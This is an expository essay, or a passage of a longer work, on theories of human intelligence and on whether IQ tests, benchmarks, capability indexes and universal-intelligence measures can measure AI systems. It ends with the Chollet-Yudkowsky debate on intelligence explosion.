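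Abilities can correlate because they help each other grow. Suppose two children, Ana and Ben, both have a natural limit of 10 units for reasoning, but Ana's limit for vocabulary is 20 and Ben's is 10. Suppose also that each ability adds a fifth of its own final level to the other. Ben ends up with 12.5 in both. Ana ends up with about 22.9 in vocabulary and 14.6 in reasoning, so her larger vocabulary has also made her better at reasoning. Across many children, the two abilities will correlate even if their natural limits are independent.

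We can't tell from test scores alone which of these accounts is right, because mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single common cause when all the abilities strengthen one another equally. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that g is already stable at age three, before the abilities have had much time to strengthen one another, but van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan dispute his reasoning. All three explanations may be partly true. Anyone trying to raise intelligence would have one thing to improve if there is a single common cause, but many under the other two accounts.

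### Rising scores

IQ scores rank people reliably within a generation, but they are much harder to compare between generations. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), the political scientist James Flynn showed that raw performance had risen quickly and that publishers' new norms were hiding this large change. Young Dutchmen's average scores on a test of abstract patterns, taken for military service, rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. This rise, which also occurred in other countries, is called the Flynn effect.

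Flynn doubted that people had become that much more intelligent. If they had, he argued, the Netherlands should have been full of geniuses and enjoying an obvious cultural renaissance. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly linked to intelligence. He later suggested that school and modern work had taught people to think in abstract categories. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a person in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the correct answer on the test is that both are mammals.

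The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) tested whether the rise in IQ scores met the condition of measurement invariance, which requires a test to relate to the underlying attribute in the same way in two groups. They found that it did not hold between generations. Scores on some tests had risen more, and on others less, than a general gain in the underlying abilities would produce. Deary and colleagues say that the cause of the Flynn effect is still mysterious, but that the effect doesn't make the tests any less valid for people of the same generation. A measure can therefore rank people well at one time and still be misleading when plotted over decades, as forecasters do with their measures of machines.

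### Gardner's separate intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence with a single score. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he proposed linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial and bodily intelligences, along with the ability to understand oneself and other people, and he later added an intelligence for the natural world. His evidence included patients who had lost one ability through brain damage but kept the rest, and prodigies who were brilliant in a single field.

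EBSCO's encyclopedia entry says it is generally accepted that standard tests cover only a few of Gardner's intelligences. The tests do leave out music and dance, but that doesn't show that the intelligences are separate. Beth Visser and colleagues (2006) gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Scores for language, logic, space, the natural world and understanding others all loaded substantially on g, while musical, bodily and self-understanding scores mostly had weaker loadings. Gardner's critics add that skill at dancing is more naturally called a talent than an intelligence. The best-supported part of his view is that particular abilities matter in their own right, and most researchers who believe in g agree.

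### Creativity

Psychologists often study creativity through tests of divergent thinking, which ask people for many ideas, such as uses for a brick, instead of one right answer. Kyung Hee Kim's 2005 review found a correlation of only 0.174 between scores on these tests and intelligence. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found a correlation of 0.25. They attribute the whole increase to correcting for the tests' unreliability.

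The correlation between IQ and creativity scores depends on the instructions and the scoring. It almost disappears when researchers present the task as a game. It is higher when they tell people to be creative and judge the originality of the ideas than when they count the ideas. Even under the most favourable conditions, it reaches only 0.31 to 0.37. A high IQ therefore makes original ideas somewhat more likely, but many people with ordinary scores have more original ideas than people with high ones.

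Thinking of uses for a brick is also very different from writing a novel or discovering a drug. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence test scores and what people had actually accomplished creatively. The correlation was higher for science than for the arts. A weak correlation across the population can still go with large differences at the extremes, especially for rare achievements, which may help explain why the gifted children grew up to hold patents at 15 times the usual rate. A patent also usually requires years of technical training, which IQ predicts well.

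According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity only up to a certain level, usually an IQ of 120. Kim found correlations between intelligence and creativity of 0.235 below that level and 0.201 above it, a difference small enough to be chance. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) did find a change among 568 Chinese children, at an IQ of about 109 for the number and variety of ideas and about 117 for their originality. But people above any cut-off have a narrower range of scores, which alone tends to weaken a correlation, so such findings need careful interpretation. For achievements, evidence from gifted children counts against a threshold. Most of these results fit a weaker claim, that creative work needs some minimum of intelligence but intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

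### Judgement and common sense

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that intelligence and rationality are different things. An IQ test measures how well people can reason when they know they have to, but not whether they will bother to do so in ordinary life or weigh evidence fairly.

One of Stanovich's examples is a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people can work through both cases if someone tells them to. Stanovich reports that people with high IQs are only slightly more likely to do it unprompted.

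High scorers can also be just as partisan as low scorers. Stanovich and his colleague Richard West found that American students were much more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than an equally dangerous American car from German roads. Students with higher SAT scores showed this bias as strongly as students with lower scores.

Still, rationality and IQ overlap more than the title of Stanovich's book suggests. He, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), and total scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, almost as strongly as IQ correlates with school examination results. IQ seems to be a good guide to most of the skills that rational thinking requires, but a poor guide to whether people examine their own side's arguments.

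Robert Sternberg, another psychologist, has studied "practical intelligence", which is closer to everyday common sense. It relies on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up from experience without being taught. To measure it, he and Richard Wagner described problems at work, such as how to win the confidence of a new boss, and asked people to rate possible responses. People scored higher the closer their ratings were to those of experts. Among 45 managers on a leadership course, tacit knowledge correlated at about 0.6 with performance in a business simulation, while IQ correlated at about 0.4.

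Linda Gottfredson, a leading defender of g, attacked this research in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). Sternberg had claimed that practical intelligence was a general ability, distinct from g, that predicted success in life at least as well as g did. Gottfredson replied that he relied on a few small, unusual samples and reported the results selectively. Managers, for instance, have got through education and promotion, so their IQs probably vary less than other people's, which weakens any correlation with IQ.

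Employers use similar exercises, known as situational judgement tests, which have much more evidence behind them. Sackett and colleagues put the tests' correlation with job performance at 0.26, slightly below the revised 0.31 for cognitive ability. So tests of practical judgement predict something useful, but there is little sign of a second general intelligence as powerful as the first.

### Intuition

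Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying experts whose intuitions are very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They treat intuition as a form of recognition. For example, an experienced fire commander notices cues in a burning building that resemble earlier fires, and knows what to do without comparing the options or being able to explain the choice.

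Kahneman and Klein say that intuitive judgements are reliable when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen next and the person has learned those cues through long practice with good feedback. Fire commanders, chess masters and nurses who care for newborn babies can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead generally can't, however clever they are, because there are no regular cues to learn. Confidence doesn't show that an intuition is reliable, since people feel just as sure of intuitions that have no basis.

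Much of this skill is therefore specific to a particular field. A chess master has no special intuition about fires. A general ability to pick up hidden patterns might still help people acquire it, and Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested for one in *Implicit Learning as an Ability* (2010). English sixth-formers responded to signals on a screen that followed a complicated and slightly unreliable sequence, which they could learn without noticing. Their performance was less closely related to their intelligence scores than deliberate learning was, and it was unrelated to their working memory. It did help predict their French and German exam results.

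## Does a test score mean the same thing when a machine earns it?

Psychologists know what a high IQ score predicts because they have compared people's scores with their later exam results, jobs and patents. That evidence applies to machines only if the tests have measurement invariance, meaning that equally able people and machines get the same score on average. For example, if students still learning English misread some of the questions on an arithmetic test, they will score lower than native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic, and the test will understate their ability.

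People and machines differ far more than those pupils do. Repeating eight digits backwards tests a person's working memory because the digits are gone once the psychologist has read them out. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of working memory. The model may also have seen the questions in training. Psychologists can infer a lot from a few tests only because abilities are correlated in people, which needn't be true of machines. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else.

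*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether human test items measure the same property in machines. It adds that testers don't know whether scores mean the same thing for differently built systems, or how to make test conditions comparable when some systems have extra memory or software tools. More studies of people can't answer these questions.

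### Machines taking IQ tests

By 2024, language models could beat the average person on IQ tests, according to research cited by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. They argue that skill at such puzzles is, at best, correlated with a wider set of abilities in one species, humans.

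Even converting the model's right answers into an IQ is awkward. The scale compares people with others of their age, and a model has no age group, so the tester has to choose one, usually adults. An "IQ of 130" then means the model got as many answers right as a person who outscores about 98% of adults. It doesn't show how the model ranks among machines, and the studies linking IQ to school and work don't cover models.

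The model may also have seen the questions before. Published test questions, often with their answers, end up in the web pages that companies use as training text, a problem known as contamination. Testers can check for it by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, which suggests that contamination had raised their original scores. Scores can be inflated even if developers act in good faith, because when many researchers spend years working on one popular benchmark, they end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular.

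A high score on unpublished questions is better evidence than the same score on published ones, because the model can't have memorised the answers. It shows that the model can solve unfamiliar puzzles of that type about as often as a person at a certain rank among test-takers. But the model may still not have the other abilities that usually accompany puzzle-solving in a person.

### How well do benchmarks measure what they name?

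Most AI tests are benchmarks that researchers wrote for machines, so they avoid some problems of borrowed human tests. Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences to see how well their designers had established construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the ideas they defined were contested, such as harmlessness. Only 53% presented evidence of construct validity.

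Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference or chance. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The choice of questions can also mislead. Contestants in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, may not use calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made from these questions won't measure how well a model handles awkward numbers. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths problems, but call for more care when people draw conclusions about "logical reasoning" from results on "maths problems".

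About half of the papers in the review gave no reason to think that a rising score meant greater ability. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was.

### A definition of AGI from human psychology

Another approach takes its list of abilities from psychology. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. It comes from a century of factor analysis and has shaped most modern IQ tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult.

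Their test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nine out of ten for general knowledge. It got seven for reasoning about new problems, three for speed and zero for storing new long-term memories.

Users often work around that last weakness by putting everything the model needs, such as a project's code, into its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that long inputs are expensive and won't be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience. For shorter jobs, though, an employer may not care which ability the system uses.

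They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia but could still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every area, and compares models using several kinds of average that penalise weak spots to different degrees. For example, a system that scores 50% on all ten abilities has the same ordinary average as one that scores 100% on five and zero on the rest. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, the first system still gets 50% but the second gets zero. GPT-5 would also get zero, because of its memory score.

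But changing the average doesn't make the tests invariant. The ten abilities come from a theory of how people differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that choosing how to adapt and weight the tests for AI is a separate step that evidence about people doesn't support. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

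### Is there a general factor across AI models?

Researchers can also look for patterns in AI models' scores by treating each model as a test-taker and applying the same factor analysis that produced g from people's scores.

Burnell and colleagues made the first attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). According to the summary in Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between tasks across 29 models was 0.56, and the analysis produced three factors, which Burnell and colleagues called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit was below the usual standard, as expected with such a small sample.

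In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and cut the list to 591 because many models were near-copies of others. The 12 tests ranged from school mathematics to medicine and history. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–50% in people.

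Later studies also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports one that accounted for about half of the variation in its data. The percentage depends partly on which tests the researchers include, since similar tests correlate more strongly. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that they had no test of spatial ability, which may have raised their figure.

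A general factor this strong makes it hard to show that benchmarks measure separate abilities. If mathematical ability is distinct from other abilities, two maths benchmarks should correlate much more strongly with each other than either does with a coding benchmark. But Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, not much higher than the 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

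The abilities that did show up also differed from those psychologists find in people. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to fall into four groups taken from human psychology, but that model failed. They had classified HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, as a test of reasoning. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 with a reasoning test made of elementary maths problems. Measurement invariance first requires that tests group the same way for people and machines. These results suggest they don't, though Ilić and Gignac didn't give the same tests to people.

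### Size, age and shared training

Kearns objects that the general factor may largely reflect the size of the models. Developers choose how many parameters (adjustable weights) a model has, and larger models usually do better at everything. In Burnell's sample, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, so size accounted for about 29% of the variation. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size as one influence on ability rather than as ability itself. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis did.

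Release dates cause a similar problem. If we tested children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better on all three. To find a general ability, we would have to compare children of the same age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made an equivalent adjustment for release date to the scores of 19 AI models on five benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 90% of the variation before the adjustment and still accounted for 77% after it.

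Krakauer also suggests that the factor is weaker among newer models. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. He notes that four models are too few to establish a change.

Neither size nor date explains the whole factor. Another possible cause is that AI companies train their models on much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Children who attended the same school and prepared for the same exams might also have unusually similar strengths.

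Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look almost the same either way. The difference matters to forecasters because abilities that nobody tests would rise along with the index in a deep world but could stay flat in a contingent one.

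Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest pattern in its data, which it calls "Claudiness", though the pattern was only borderline significant. Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at operating software over many steps and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This matched Anthropic's apparent priorities at the time, so effort on one ability hadn't fully carried over to the others. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although such training may also improve other abilities.

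### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this general factor into a scale. It adapts item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. The index uses 41 benchmarks in place of questions. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is

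score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 140 and the slope is 0.2, a model at 130 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 160 should score 98%. A lower slope means the benchmark's questions vary more in difficulty, so scores rise more gradually. With a slope of 0.1, the model at 150 would score only 73%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results.

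The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. In one set of Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 70% on GSM8K, and GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-4 took both tests, scoring 92% on GSM8K but just 1% on the competition problems. The competition problems must therefore be much harder, and GPT-5 must be far ahead of Llama 2. Llama 2 scores 117 on the index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

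*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from the previous 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so although the scores look like IQs, they aren't based on a human average.

The index has no true zero, because adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave *C* − *D*, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. A score of 174 therefore doesn't make Claude Fable 5.2 16% more capable than GPT-5, which scores 150. We can say only that it leads GPT-5 by 24 points, slightly more than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

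Models with the same score can also be good at different things. Meta's LLaMA-33B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B both have an index of about 109, but LLaMA-33B scored 44% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 76%. Epoch AI says the index may give specialised models low scores even when they are very capable in their own field, and can overrate models whose developers optimise for its benchmarks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that no single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but uses one for simplicity. Claude models did better than the paper predicted at fixing software bugs and worse than predicted on a geography test that uses images.

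### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any single scale of intelligence is a mistake. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and there is no natural way to decide how much each should count. A researcher could choose a set of weights and calculate that a system's intelligence is 3.56, but equally reasonable weights might give a very different result.

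They apply this to the intelligence explosion. A graph of exponential growth in intelligence needs a vertical axis that measures intelligence, and no such axis can exist if intelligence has no proper order from less to more. Something narrower, such as the number of research problems solved each year, could still grow exponentially.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace a single scale of intelligence with a distinction between "familiar" intelligence, which works much as ours does, and "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They expect AI to remain strange because its structure and history are so unlike ours. It could become far better than people in many areas without its abilities ever resembling a person's.

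Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss adversarial images, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image-recognition program mislabels them. Some critics conclude that the program never understood what it was recognising. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which such programs responded consistently to features of images that people can't see. The programs were using real information in an unfamiliar way. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

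By this reasoning, neither a sceptic who points to one absurd mistake nor an enthusiast who points to one high score, such as a high IQ, has shown whether a system has general intelligence. This seems right, but repeated failures across many kinds of task would still show that an ability is limited, however strange the system is.

Their case against a single scale is weaker. They say, relying partly on Gardner, that intellectual skills correlate poorly even within a species. But Carroll's re-analysis of human test results found the opposite, and scores correlate even more strongly across AI models. If scores rise and fall together, most reasonable weightings will rank the models in nearly the same order. This reply applies only to the kinds of task that benchmarks cover, and it doesn't help much in comparing a model with a person, because their strengths are so different.

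### Can an index predict without measuring one thing?

Forecasters can accept much of this criticism and still use an index. If they only want to predict what the next model will do, they need the pattern in the scores (what Krakauer calls "psychometric g") to continue, whatever causes it.

Some evidence suggests that such predictions work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The paper fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Part of this success must come from both measures rising over time, as almost any two measures of AI progress would.

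Kearns describes a more demanding test by Ruan and colleagues. They reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three underlying capabilities, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. They used weaker models' results to predict how well stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. These predictions were more accurate than predictions based on parameter counts or computing power. Kearns's own statistical model, which separates capability from size, predicted results on new benchmarks even better.

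These tests concern abilities that researchers could measure. An index can predict an unmeasured ability only if that ability rises with the measured ones, which is hard to check. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders rarely know what a company trained its models on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for those models.

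If we live in Epoch AI's contingent world, progress on each ability depends on someone continuing to pay for it. AI companies have strong reasons to pay for skill at AI research, so an index could keep tracking many parts of that skill even if intelligence is not a single thing. It would be less reliable for the parts that are hard to train or test, such as judging which line of research deserves years of work.

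## Is there a general intelligence that can be measured in any system?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence because they see no natural way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a way to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure doesn't refer to any particular human ability, and it applies to anything that receives information and takes actions, whether a person, a chess computer or a program that picks its actions at random.

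### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter started from definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but each environment has its own rules for what earns reward, so the goal might be winning at chess or solving a puzzle. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

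Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *μ* is an environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it, which is at most 1. The sum covers every such environment whose rules a computer could follow. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. An environment's weight in the sum is 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

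Two of Legg and Hutter's toy environments show how this works. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down", and on turn *k* it earns 2^(−*k*) if its last two choices were different. The first reward comes on turn 3, so an agent that always alternates earns 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4, and one that chooses at random earns 1/8 on average. The second is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom on turn *k* earns 2^(−*k*−4). Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down and earns 2^(−*k*). Rewards start on turn 2, so an agent that always rests earns 1/32 in total and one that keeps climbing earns 1/6. Success therefore depends on planning one step ahead.

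Suppose the shortest program for the alternation game is three bits shorter than the one for the slide. The alternation game then counts 2³ = 8 times as much. Agent A alternates perfectly but never climbs, and agent B chooses at random in the alternation game but always climbs in the slide. With weights of 8 and 1, A scores 8 × 1/4 + 1/32 ≈ 2.03 and B scores 8 × 1/8 + 1/6 ≈ 1.17, so A ranks as more intelligent.

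Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. It earns a great deal of reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher. They are less sure about people, and wonder whether they would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

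### Limits of the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they offer a definition of intelligence, not a test. They suggest estimating the score by using randomly generated programs as environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) try to turn the definition into a practical test, which they warn is not straightforward.

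A deeper difficulty is that *K* depends on the machine that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine can add only a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. A few bits matter little for a description a million bits long but a lot for the simplest environments, which have the largest weights. Suppose that on another machine the slide has the shorter program, by three bits. A then scores 1/4 + 8/32 = 0.5 and B scores 1/8 + 8/6 ≈ 1.46, so B now ranks as more intelligent.

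Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change in this way. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple, but they admit having no elegant solution. Their measure therefore reduces Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem without removing it, because a researcher no longer has to weight every task separately but still has to choose a reference machine.

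The reason for favouring simple environments is also disputed. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter treat this preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence, and they weight environments so that agents that follow it do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

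A more practical problem for forecasters is that universal intelligence gives almost no weight to designing a computer chip or a drug, because either task would take an enormously long program to describe. An AI system could go from useless to brilliant at both with almost no change in its score. The scale also has a ceiling, the score of a theoretical agent called AIXI, which always picks the action with the highest expected reward. As with Hutter's chess programs, the ceiling comes from the scale and doesn't limit what machines can do.

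### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Lifeboat Foundation's version of his essay is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, but the essay also appeared under a title that described such an explosion as impossible. He cites a 2015 survey in which 29% of AI researchers thought an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

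Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if a coin is flipped three times and all eight possible sequences are equally likely, two heads are followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another, so any rule for predicting the third flip will be right half the time. The same would be true after a thousand heads. Chollet concludes that intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems, and that people, like octopuses, are good at being what they are.

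Yudkowsky replies that we don't live in a world where all sequences are equally likely. After a thousand heads, another head is a very good bet. He describes a series of predictors, each more general than the last. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Another uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. That is one half before any flips and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails, so the rule can learn the bias of any coin. But it can't detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would notice. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction on which Legg and Hutter built their measure, would learn any pattern that a short enough program can produce.

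This reply succeeds because the theorem gives patternless worlds as much weight as orderly ones, and a machine doesn't have to do well in patternless worlds to surpass people in ours. Legg and Hutter's weights also avoid the theorem, because they favor orderly worlds. But Yudkowsky has shown only that some minds are more general than others. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so its place at the top of the series doesn't tell us how far beyond people a real machine could go.

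Chollet next argues that a mind works only in a suitable body, upbringing and culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and says that children who grow up in the wild can't learn language later. On this view, improving only an AI system's "brain" would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else. Yudkowsky answers that people can function on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, and could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. He agrees that any mind needs some experience, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that Braga and Logan also discuss, which needed only three days.

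Yudkowsky is right that needing "some" experience doesn't mean needing "a lot", and Chollet doesn't estimate how much a machine would need. But Yudkowsky only shifts the burden of proof when he says he sees no strong reason why a machine couldn't overtake human scientific reasoning as AlphaGo Zero overtook human Go players. AlphaGo Zero could play as fast as its hardware allowed, and the rules determined who had won, but many scientific questions can't be tested that quickly or settled by fixed rules.

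Chollet also says that civilisation, not the individual brain, solves hard problems. Building an AI system takes many people, along with books, computers and the work of earlier generations, and he says brains were never an important bottleneck. He expects AI systems to join this collective effort, but doesn't expect any of them to design something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster. They have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would often have to wait for their computers. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters.

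The chess game disproves any general rule that one mind can't outdo a large group. But Chollet needs the rule only for designing AI, and Yudkowsky responds by asking what makes that case special, which again leaves Chollet to supply the argument. The thought experiment is more persuasive. Even if 50 is far too high, it is hard to believe that such fast researchers would make no difference, so brains must be a bottleneck to some extent. AI systems have since begun to do part of this work. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI said in 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously carried out the later stages of training for another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol was helping to build a smaller model than itself, so this is not an example of AI building a better successor.

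### Do people with very high IQs gain exceptional power?

Chollet argues that if the brain determined what people can achieve, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Long-term studies of gifted children support a position between the two, because the highest scorers earned far more patents than other people, but most of them earned none.

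Yudkowsky's main reply is that people are too similar to show what greater differences would do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, and it could not have contained complicated machinery that other brains lack. Suppose an ability depends on ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a thousand will inherit all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complicated abilities can therefore evolve only when almost everyone has almost all the parts, so the differences between people are small variations on a shared design. Yudkowsky adds that the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, yet nobody concludes from this that people can't reach the Moon.

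This defeats Chollet's inference, because a narrow range of human ability can't set a limit for machines. The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to interpret. People have had roughly their present brains for most of the past 200,000 years, but they reached the Moon only at the end of that time, after building up enough knowledge and industry. A human brain was necessary but nowhere near sufficient. The comparison suggests that a much better brain would eventually make an enormous difference, but it doesn't show how soon, and a forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on the speed.

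Chollet says that systems that feed on their own success, such as science, investment and military empires, run into new bottlenecks and end up making linear progress or levelling off. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes the general claim. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, though he blames bureaucracy. Neither has a unit for scientific progress, so calling it "linear" is only an impression. Ord's example of chess ratings shows how much can depend on the choice of scale.

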